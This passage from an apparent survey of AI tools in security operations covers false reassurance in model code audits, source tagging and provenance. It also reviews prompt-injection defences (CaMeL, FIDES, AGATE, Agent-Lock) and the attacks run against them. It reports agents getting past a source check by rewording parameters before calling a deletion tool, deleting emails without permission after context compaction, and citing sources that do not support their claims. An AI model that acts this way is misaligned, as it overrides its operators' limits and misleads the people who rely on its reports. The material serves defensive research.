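False reassurance did more damage than false alarms. It reduced DeepSeek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, and cut detection by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any configuration. They raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

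In its answers, DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. A reassurance suggests to a model that it can stop looking, while a warning gives it something to look for. This pattern was common, but in one sample qwen-plus disputed false reassurances more often than false alarms and lost almost no accuracy. In a later sample, false reassurance lowered its detection rate by 11 points.

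Liu and Gao then asked DeepSeek-chat only to check the notes. It refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise both. The results differed more when counted by function. Among 57 pairs, it refuted every false reassurance for 36 vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 repaired ones. This may be because it is harder to prove that a check is missing from the code than to find one that exists.

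They also tried several ways to make models more careful during the audit itself. Rewording reassurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the original functions. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help, even when the line contradicted the note.

Checking each claim in a separate call worked better. The model then received the confirmed notes and a list of claims that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes were falsely reassuring, without reducing it when they were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was six points and not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of model calls.

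These were isolated functions with constructed errors, so any lesson for a SOC is tentative. A similar false reassurance in a SOC might be "EDR found no malware on WEB-04" when the EDR software had stopped reporting, or "203.0.113.7 belongs to an approved scanner" when it does not. It seems worthwhile to check such statements separately before a tool closes an alert.

Models can also accept false alarms. A model can refute a false alarm about code by reading the few lines in front of it, but may need another query to refute one about a server. The university SOC's Companion accepted an alert's background information about malware as a finding, and the models in Barnes's simulations often acted against harmless targets. Security teams shouldn't assume that their tools will treat warnings more sceptically than reassurances.

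### Two feeds, one source

A chain can make evidence look stronger without changing any facts. This happens in false corroboration, where several reports appear to support each other but come from the same source. In the WEB-04 case, an AI tool may count feeds A and B as two sources even though B copies A.

If two feeds each wrongly list one harmless address in 100 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly list the same address only about once in 10,000. But if the second feed copies everything in the first, both will wrongly list one harmless address in 100. A tool that treats the copies as independent underestimates the risk of a shared error by a factor of 100.

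The number of apparent sources can grow along the chain. A reputation service that draws on feed B would appear to be a third source. If the AI tool writes "malicious, two sources" in the ticket, another model may retrieve that ticket during a later investigation and count it as a fourth source. All four would depend on feed A's original listing.

Asking several models for a verdict doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same listings. Jamshidi and colleagues note that low variation between models working in parallel can be a sign of shared failures. Mishra's design compares later steps with a summary of three retrieved documents in case the top result is wrong, but this offers little protection if all three contain the same error.

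A check between steps would probably miss false corroboration too, because each fact is correct on its own. An expiry check could make the problem worse. If feed B copied feed A's listing without its date, the check would discard the original once it expired but keep the copy, which would then look like a current listing from an independent source.

To avoid this, the tool has to count original sources instead of listings, so it needs a record of where feed B got its information. Without that record, the tool should not describe the feeds as independent. It can look for evidence that feed A could not have supplied, such as the EDR record of which program on WEB-04 opened the connection. An unknown program running from a temporary folder would strengthen the case against the server, while the company's usual update program would weaken it.

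## Tagging evidence with its source

A SOC can record where each piece of evidence came from in a source tag. The tag needs more than the source's name, because a single source can contain data from different parties. In WEB-04's web log, for example, the server itself recorded the remote address, but the remote party supplied the text in another field. A tag that contained only "web log" would make both fields look equally trustworthy.

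### What a tag holds

A useful tag has eight parts:

- **Source:** the system or feed that supplied the evidence.
- **Field:** the part of the record that the evidence comes from.
- **Event identifier:** a number that lets anyone find the original record.
- **Time:** when the event happened or the source published the information.
- **Possible writers:** everyone who could have chosen the content of the field.
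- **Confidence:** how sure the source is.
- **Expiry:** the date after which the source no longer stands by the information.
- **Sharing restrictions:** who else may receive it.

Who could have written a piece of evidence matters most for prompt injection, and a team can often work this out in advance. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) does this for CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services. When someone requests a stored file, Amazon determines the time, source address, access key, account, storage location, request type and any error code. The client chooses the file name and the user agent, a line of text naming the client program. Amazon records both unchanged, so an attacker can write an instruction in either.

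Their prototype groups events into sessions using only fields that Amazon sets, so attackers can't break up the record of their activity by changing the user agent. The design also calls for code to shorten the client's text and mark it as data before a model reads it, but the researchers haven't built that part. None of their ten test scenarios contained planted instructions.

A log field can be misleading even if it is safe from tampering. For example, the source address is normally the one that sent the request, but an attacker may have rented that address an hour earlier.

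### Labels that threat intelligence already carries

Threat feeds often include some of these parts. STIX 2.1, a standard from the industry body OASIS, defines a common format for threat intelligence. A STIX indicator describes something to look for, such as an address, and has fields for its creator, its creation time, a confidence from 0 to 100, and the start and end of its validity. Feed A's listing would have a `confidence` of 60 and a `valid_until` date of 14 November.

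The confidence value is how sure the publisher is of its own information. One of the standard's scales treats 30 to 69 as medium, so 60 on that scale means medium confidence, not a 60% chance that WEB-04's connection was an attack. The confidence value and the end date are optional. If a publisher leaves out the end date, the indicator formally never expires, and a tool that checks only whether an end date has passed will still accept it years later.

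STIX can also show that one listing comes from another. A publisher can pass on a record unchanged under its original identifier, or create a new record with a "derived from" link to the old one. If feed B did either, code could recognise the copy. But feed B can also publish a new record under its own name without a link, and that is still valid STIX.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which the incident-response association FIRST maintains, covers sharing. Version 2.0 has these labels:

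| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

STIX records can carry TLP labels, which limit how information may be shared. An AI tool has to respect these limits in outside lookups as well as in its reports. The labels don't indicate accuracy, so a TLP:RED report isn't necessarily more accurate than a TLP:CLEAR one. STIX also identifies the creator of a record, but the creator may not have written all the text in it, since a description field may quote an attacker at length.

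### The tags for WEB-04

With the remaining details invented, the tags for four pieces of evidence in the WEB-04 case could look like this:

| Part of the tag | Feed A's listing | Feed B's listing | Address in the web log | Text in the web log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Feed A | Feed B, copied from feed A | WEB-04's web server | WEB-04's web server |
| Field | Address | Address | Remote address | User agent |
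| Event identifier | A-4471 | B-9020 | W-5310 | W-5310 |
| Time | 31 October | 2 November | 28 November, 02:14 | 28 November, 02:14 |
| Possible writers | Feed A's publisher | Feed A's and feed B's publishers | The web server | The remote party |
| Confidence | 60 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Expiry | 14 November | Not stated | None | None |
| Sharing | TLP:GREEN | TLP:GREEN | Internal | Internal |

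Ordinary code can now establish that the two listings have one original source and that feed A's listing had expired by 28 November. It can treat feed B's copy as expired too, because the tag leads back to feed A. It can also identify the user agent as text written by an outsider, even though it is in the same record as the address.

### The lowest-trust rule

Tags limit an AI tool only if code checks them before the tool acts. This is the idea behind information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that attaches labels to data and carries them through each operation. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the labels most often record integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret).

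When a program combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest trust level among them:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), ..., trust(input *n*))

Permission to read narrows in a similar way. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both. The paper also gives two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

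Suppose a model reads the whole web log entry for WEB-04 and proposes blocking 203.0.113.7. The user agent in that entry is untrusted, so the proposal is also untrusted and the firewall policy rejects it. This happens even if the model ignored the user agent, because nobody can reliably tell from an answer which words in the input influenced it.

The label shows only whether an outsider could have influenced the result, not how strong the evidence is. Two independent reports from outside the company support a conclusion better than one, but the rule still labels the combination untrusted. A team therefore needs separate checks for expiry, confidence and the number of original sources.

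### Why almost everything becomes untrusted

An agent that follows this rule soon has little trusted data left. After it reads one untrusted field, its next query, its summary and its severity rating are all untrusted. If it saves the summary in a ticket, the output of the next agent to read the ticket becomes untrusted too. This spread is usually called label creep, and *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses it. Label creep affects a SOC almost immediately, since most alerts contain something an outsider wrote.

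Tagging is difficult partly because a language model reads everything as one stream of text. Conventional software can label each variable separately, but choosing which parts of a model's input to label and track is an open problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents may become unusable without safe, automated rules for relaxing labels.

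One remedy is to divide the work among several agents, so that only some of them read untrusted text. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement* finds that adding agents reduces the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five agents that all communicate with each other have 10 connections, while ten agents have 45.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tests such a method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the method removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed influential inputs in 3.9% of episodes. These misses let no attack through in that test, but an attacker who knew the method could try to write text that influences the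 model without being detected.

A team can also keep the text away from the model that makes decisions and give that model only strictly parsed values, such as a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list. A parsed date may be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction to delete a watchlist. CaMeL and FIDES build on this separation.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL at Google DeepMind in 2025. It uses two language models, and only one of them reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and extend it with examples from security operations. If an analyst asked CaMeL to find the address that contacted WEB-04 and block it, the request would go through these steps:

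1. The privileged model receives the analyst's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to read the log, extract the address and block it. The model has not read the log at this point.
2. An interpreter, the ordinary code that runs the plan, calls the log search. It tags each result with its sources and the people who may read it.
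3. The interpreter gives the log text to the quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns the address in a fixed structure.
4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable with its tags. The privileged model does not read the log text, so the text can't give it instructions.
5. Before the firewall call, a policy written as code examines the call, its arguments and their tags. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

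Text planted in the log can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, such as that of the supplier's mail server. That address is tagged as coming from untrusted text, so the policy can prevent it from being blocked.

But a policy that refused every such value would be useless to a SOC, since the addresses it wants to block nearly always come from outside data. A better policy would accept an address from the field the server wrote and refuse one from the user agent field. The interpreter can apply this policy only if the log search returns the fields separately.

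The policy check also comes late. An agent can complete a long analysis and reach the step where it isolates a machine before the check finds that a required approval is missing. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. One of its rules forbids a plan from isolating a machine whose name came from the quarantined model unless an earlier step has confirmed it. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of the failure and can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

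*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance", a phrase too vague to show how much performance is lost. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features that make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a purpose-built language. For a SOC, the larger obstacle may be that the plan is written in advance. An analyst often decides what to search for next after reading the last result, so the plan needs a branch for each likely finding.

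### FIDES: hiding text and releasing small answers

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent choose each step as it goes:

1. Code around each tool labels the fields that the tool returns.
2. The system compares each label with the label of the conversation so far. If a field is less trusted, the system stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
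3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents.
4. If it needs to know something about the contents, it puts a question to a quarantined model that has no tools. It also sets the form of the answer, such as yes or no.
5. The planning model can then reveal the answer. The answer's label records its type as well as its trust level, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text.
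6. Before each tool call, code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

The type matters because it limits how much an attacker can communicate. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice among eight options carries three, and an IPv4 address carries 32, while free text has no such limit.

In a SOC, though, a one-bit answer can determine the whole decision. If the question is whether a connection is malicious, an attacker who changes the answer from yes to no succeeds without giving the planning model any instruction. A team should therefore use such answers to choose what to investigate next, but not to close an alert or start a block.

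Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a simple agent that reads everything directly. Both used GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks. The averages in the last row give each environment equal weight:

| Tasks completed | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
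| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With the checks on, label creep halved the simple agent's average. FIDES scored about 8 percentage points higher under the same checks, and the researchers emphasise this comparison. But a team that replaced an unprotected agent with the full FIDES system would have seen its average fall by about 34 points, from 84.3% to 50.0%.

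The loss depends heavily on the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beat the simple agent by 16 points when both had checks. Without checks, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model when it should have. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose less.

The security results were much better. In tests with planted instructions, the simple agent without checks carried out 152 attacks, while no agent with checks carried out any. These counts exclude cases that the researchers believed AgentDojo had scored wrongly. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A SOC has to choose its labels without knowing where the next attack will appear. The tested version also didn't force answers into a fixed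 form, so the results don't show how well that protection works.

Hiding untrusted text can lead an agent to act on incomplete evidence. In one banking task, the model had to change the user's password if a suspicious transaction had taken place. FIDES showed it the trusted amounts and dates but hid the untrusted descriptions. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted the task as complete, and the action broke no policy. A SOC agent could similarly isolate a server because of a large data transfer without reading the field that identifies the transfer as a backup.

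*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests FIDES against a competing system, NeuroTaint, on scenarios chosen by NeuroTaint's developers. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of the 140 scenarios in which untrusted content did not reach the action, compared with one for NeuroTaint. FIDES also missed 23 of the 40 in which the content influenced the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this second gap, which arises because FIDES tracks the direct movement of data and not everything an observer could infer from the agent's decisions.

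FIDES has since moved beyond research. Microsoft now offers it as a component of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### AGATE: matching text against known sources

Tags are hard to carry through a model, so a later design, *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tries to recover the source afterwards. AGATE is software that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent reads a file or a web page, AGATE registers 12-character pieces of the content, along with some whole values and the file's path. Before a tool call that crosses a protected boundary, such as a message to an outside address, it searches the call's arguments for registered content. If it finds a match, a fixed policy decides, without using a language model, whether data from that source may go to that destination.

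AGATE checks separately whether the agent has permission for the call. In one test, a file falsely claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE accepts permission only from the operator's settings or from an approval event in the software that runs the agent, so the claim in the file did not count as permission. When the operator's list of permitted tools was empty, AGATE refused the refund.

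Copying is also a normal part of work, so matching can block legitimate actions. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios contained at least one refusal. The study attributes five of the eight refusals to legitimate reuse of content, two to file names that matched by mistake, and one to a transfer that did break the configured policy. It did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. An earlier version also refused four calls because the agent's description of the call repeated something the agent had read. Checking only the fields that the tool would transmit removed those errors.

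An agent can get around the source check by rewording a request's parameters. In a test with a simulated mailbox, AGATE refused a request because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the parameters and called the permanent-deletion tool, and AGATE let the request through. Zhang and colleagues list translation and inference as other ways around the check.

Both problems would affect a SOC. Every proposed block copies an address from an alert, so the policy must explicitly allow addresses to pass from logs to the firewall tool. If a model rewrites "listed with confidence 60, expired 14 November" as "known malicious address", the summary may no longer contain any text that matches feed A and could identify it as the source.

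### Agent-Lock's trust score

The Agent-Lock prototype, which also protects Tier-0 assets with fixed rules, gives each combination of source and field a trust score between 0 and 1. The user agent and the remote address in WEB-04's web log would therefore have separate scores. After each decision, the system updates the score of the evidence it used:

new score = (1 − rate) × old score + rate × outcome

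The outcome is 1 if the result was good and 0 if it was bad. The rate sets how quickly the score changes, and the score must reach a threshold before the evidence can justify a disruptive action. Addington gives no values for either, so the following numbers are only an illustration. With a rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.80, a source that starts at 0.85 and has one bad outcome falls below the threshold:

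0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.765

Two good outcomes bring it back:

0.9 × 0.765 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7885

0.9 × 0.7885 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.810

A score like this can show that a feed is getting worse, which a fixed label can't. But it can also give a source more trust than it deserves. A thousand harmless user-agent strings don't show that the next one is safe, because a different person may have written it. An attacker could also supply accurate evidence until a source passes the threshold and then supply a false record. Addington's proof covers only the opposite case, in which bad outcomes reduce the number of actions the system allows. A team should therefore cap the score of any field that outsiders can write.

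Adjusting trust by outcome can also penalize a source that was correct. Addington suggests judging the outcome partly by whether the action was safe. If a block stopped an attack but also cut off a supplier, the feed would lose trust even though its listing was correct.

Addington tested the source check by turning it off for the ten cases with planted instructions, and eight of the attacks succeeded. With the check on, all ten failed because the instructions came from a user agent with low trust. This is the most direct evidence that a source check can prevent harmful actions in security operations, but it rests on only ten cases.

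The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main table, where a format check alone allowed violations in 18% of the 15 hostile cases. Those cases include the ten with planted instructions, so eight successful attacks would mean a rate of at least 53%. Agent-Lock without the source check should have done no worse than a format check, since it presumably kept its other rules. The two tests may have counted different things, such as approved proposals in one and harmful actions in the other, but Addington does not explain the gap. The source check plausibly reduces successful attacks, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

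### Who writes the tag

A source check is only as reliable as whatever fills in the source. In Agent-Lock's design, code tags each log field before the model reads it. But in the paper's sample code, the rule for blocking an address looks up the trust score of the source that the model entered in its proposal. The rule also reads only the first item of evidence.

Suppose a remote party puts a claim in the user agent field of WEB-04's log that EDR has confirmed an infection. The model treats the claim as an EDR finding and proposes a block, naming the EDR software as the source. The sample rule looks up the EDR software, finds a high score and allows the block, although the claim came from the remote party. The model can also name the wrong source when there is no attacker. The Companion in the university SOC treated background information about malware as a finding from the machine, and a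 model that makes this mistake in its reasoning will probably repeat it in the source field.

In CaMeL, FIDES and AGATE, the software around the model records the source of data when it arrives, and the model can't change that record. A SOC can do the same using the event identifiers in its tags. The model would cite W-5310 and the field it used, and code would retrieve the stored tag, ignoring anything the model wrote about the source. The code could also check that the cited event exists and contains 203.0.113.7.

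These checks would catch an invented record, but a model could still cite a real one that doesn't support its claim. For example, it might claim that WEB-04 is infected and cite an EDR record that shows only a connection from WEB-04 to 203.0.113.7. Code can confirm that the record contains the address, but a person would have to read it to decide whether it shows an infection, unless a rule accepts only a specific malware verdict from the EDR software.

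Tags written by software can also be wrong. A developer may mark a field as server-written without realising that the server copies part of it from the request. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt-injection detector clears it, but warn that relying on the detector can weaken the guarantee. If the detector misses a planted instruction, the policy will treat the attacker's text as trusted every time the agent uses it.

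## Why provenance is hard to preserve

A source tag helps only while it stays attached to the evidence it describes. In the WEB-04 case, the identifier W-5310 connects the statement "WEB-04 contacted 203.0.113.7 at 02:14 on 28 November" to the entry in the web log. Before the ticket closes, the statement passes through several programs and at least one person, and any of them can keep the statement but lose the identifier.

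### From log entry to closed ticket

The link can break as soon as the SIEM receives the log. Web servers, firewalls and laptops record events in different formats, so the SIEM converts them to common field names, a step called normalisation. If the common format has no field for the web server's event identifier, the converter drops W-5310. It may also merge several fields into one "message" field, making it unclear that the remote party wrote part of it.

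The AI tool then searches the SIEM. Suppose the search function returns the sentence "WEB-04 contacted 203.0.113.7 once on 28 November" instead of the record itself. The sentence is true, but the model can't cite W-5310 because it never received that record. If its instructions require a source for every statement, it may invent one.

An analyst copies the sentence into the ticket as plain text, so the ticket doesn't include any link shown in the tool's window. The outside company that manages the firewall receives only "203.0.113.7, malicious", because its system has one field for an address and another for a verdict. After 90 days, the SIEM deletes the web log on schedule.

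Nobody in this example did anything unusual, but someone starting from the firewall company's record can't trace it back to the log entry, even if every other system kept perfect records. Giving the identifier its own field at each handover would prevent most of these breaks, though not the deletion.

### When an agent shortens its own history

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long investigation approaches that limit, the agent replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out.

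*KVMem* (2026) argues that no such summary is safe for every later question. Two investigations might differ only in feed A's expiry date, 14 November in one and 14 December in the other. The agent could shorten both histories to "feed A lists the address". A later step that checks whether the listing was valid on 28 November would then have the same input in both cases, so it couldn't be right in both. To avoid this, the agent would have to know which details will matter before it writes the summary.

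The losses can be large. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted user instructions into long histories, most of them about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and found that on average only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. In a separate test, they told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. It deleted none before compaction, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

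These tests measured how often instructions survived, so event identifiers may survive more or less often. The researchers raised survival above 90% by extracting the instructions separately and adding them to the finished summary. This method should also work well for identifiers, because they have a fixed format and ordinary code can collect them without a model. The code should store each identifier with the statement it belongs to, because a bare list wouldn't show which record supports which claim.

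### Four properties of a source link

Suppose the tool writes "Feed A currently lists 203.0.113.7 as malicious" and cites A-4471. A reader may take the citation as proof, but it can be sound in one respect and fail in another:

| Property | How to test it | Possible failure for WEB-04 |
|---|---|---|
| The output names a source | Code looks for an identifier beside each statement | The tool cites only "threat intelligence" |
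| The link opens | Code retrieves the record | A-4471 returns nothing |
| The source supports the statement | A person or another model compares the two | The listing exists but expired on 14 November |
| The source influenced the output | Someone changes or removes the source and runs the model again | The model relied on feed B and added A-4471 afterwards |

A link that doesn't open may have worked once. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents gave as sources. Between 5.4% and 18.5% didn't open, depending on the model. The researchers then searched for each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. This gave rates of 3.0% to 13.3%. They call these estimates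 conservative, but the archive misses some real pages, which would make the rates too high.

When an AI tool cites a record such as A-4471 and the security operations center (SOC) finds nothing under that identifier, the tool may have invented the identifier or the system may have deleted the record. Keeping a list of deleted records' identifiers would let the SOC tell which happened.

When given a tool for checking links, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reduced the share of broken links in their answers to less than 1%. This improvement takes little effort, but a model can pass the check by citing any page that opens, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

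### Do the sources support the claims?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether cited web pages supported the statements attached to them. They gave 14 models research questions, extracted the citations with ordinary code, retrieved the pages and had another model judge each pair. These are six of the results:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the statement |
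|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Every link from GPT-5.4 opened, but more than half of its citations failed the support test. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing longer research, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. An investigating agent that runs dozens of queries might have similar trouble, although its sources are mostly log records.

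The true support rates may be higher because the scoring was strict. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. AI companies have since released newer models.

Part of this check is easier in a SOC than on the web, because log records and listings have fields. Code can compare the statement with the expiry date in A-4471 and find that "currently" is wrong. A person still has to check judgements such as "infected".

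### Did the source influence the answer?

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term post-rationalization for cases where a model generates an answer from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that agrees with it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by planting text. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker in a Batman film. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode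 instead, although the article was still available.

A small model with seven billion parameters moved its citation to an altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. Three versions with extra search training did about as badly or slightly worse. The results suggest that models sometimes cite passages with matching words instead of the evidence behind the answer. But the altered passage contained part of the claim, so citing it had some basis, and larger models may behave differently.

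A SOC could instead test a source's influence by removing it and running the tool again. For WEB-04, removing feed A's listing might change nothing because feed B's copy contains the same information, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that feed A had no influence. The test has to remove the original and every copy, and it works only if the team still has the inputs and the same version of the model.

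### What an execution record should contain

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what AI agents do. It separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that led to it. For example, text planted in WEB-04's web log could cause a block without being evidence that the block was justified.

Some parts of a record are also more reliable than others. The software around the model can log directly that the tool read A-4471 and then produced a proposal. Whether A-4471 supports the proposal is a judgement that a person or another model makes later. The model's citations and stated reasons are the least reliable part, since they are also model output. More detailed logging doesn't remove this difference, so *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends logging each step and using the remaining budget for human judgements and the ability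 to replay a run.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action. For the block in the WEB-04 case, they might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | Block 203.0.113.7 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their version and their verdict |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what the approval screen showed |
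| Execution | The exact command sent to the firewall |
| Effects | The new firewall rule, or an error |
| Context | W-5310, A-4471 and B-9020, with a hash of each |
| Code | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | Any other agent that requested the action |

They leave out the model's reasoning text because it varies between models and versions, it can contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

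### A PROV record for the WEB-04 block

PROV is a vocabulary for describing provenance, published as a standard by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a log entry or a firewall rule. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity.

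Suppose the AI tool proposed blocking 203.0.113.7 and an analyst applied the block. A short PROV record could look like this, with times and some formal details left out:

```
entity(W-5310)
entity(A-4471, [confidence="60", expires="14 November"])
entity(B-9020)
entity(proposal)
entity(firewall-rule)
activity(assessment)
activity(blocking)
agent(AI-tool)
agent(analyst)

wasDerivedFrom(B-9020, A-4471)
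used(assessment, W-5310, -)
used(assessment, A-4471, -)
used(assessment, B-9020, -)
wasGeneratedBy(proposal, assessment, -)
used(blocking, proposal, -)
wasGeneratedBy(firewall-rule, blocking, -)
wasAssociatedWith(assessment, AI-tool, -)
wasAssociatedWith(blocking, analyst, -)
```

A reader can follow these lines from the firewall rule back to the proposal, the assessment and the three pieces of evidence. The `wasDerivedFrom` line shows that feed B copied feed A. A `used` line means only that the assessment read a record, not that the record affected the result or justified it. PROV has no standard relation for "supports", so a team would have to add one and decide who fills it in.

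### Reconstructing the decision in March

In March, an auditor asks why the company blocked an address that one of its suppliers was using. The SIEM deleted W-5310 on 26 February, but the PROV record survives. The auditor can establish from it that the tool read two listings from the same original source, that feed A's listing had expired two weeks before the connection, and that an analyst applied the block.

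The auditor can't read what the remote party wrote in the log, so they can't check it for a planted instruction or confirm that the entry contained 203.0.113.7 and not a similar address that the tool misread.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) offers a way to report such a mixed result. Before looking at any records, the auditor writes down the claim, the policy and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

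A-4471's expiry date contradicts the claim that every block in November rested on a valid listing, and one bad case is enough to disprove it. The claim that no block followed a planted instruction cannot be checked for WEB-04 because the log entry is gone. To support either claim, the auditor would need evidence about every block that month.

An undecidable verdict doesn't mean that a rule was broken. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, a company requires a person to approve certain emails but has lost the hour of approval records that covers one of them. Reporting a violation would be an error, because someone may have approved the email during that hour.

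Nobody can recover a log entry from its hash, so a stored hash of W-5310 would help only if a copy turned up in a backup for the auditor to check. Copying the time, the remote address and the remote party's text into the case file would answer more of the auditor's questions, but it would also keep data that the company meant to delete.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Usually each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the previous entry:

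hash(*n*) = H(hash(*n* − 1), entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the value entry 41 depends on. A digital signature also shows which key signed the entries. But someone who controls both the log and the key can edit entry 40 and recalculate everything after it, so another party should hold a recent hash for comparison.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a ledger of this kind for a SOC. In this system, a trained program chooses which source to query next, and a language model explains the recommendation to an analyst. For each decision, the signed, append-only ledger records the network's state, the action, the time, the program's version and the evidence cited.

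Such a ledger can show that an entry hasn't changed, but not that it was true when the system wrote it. If the entry for WEB-04 falsely cited "two independent sources", the ledger would preserve the false statement exactly, and an auditor would still find the signature valid. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a matching hash also doesn't show that whoever made a record had the authority to act.

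The paper is also inconsistent about whether the ledger stores the exact network state or a hash of that state. A hash would let an auditor verify a saved copy of the network map but not recover a lost one. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how quickly the system loads data, raises alerts and responds, and how accurately it detects attacks, but they didn't test the ledger.

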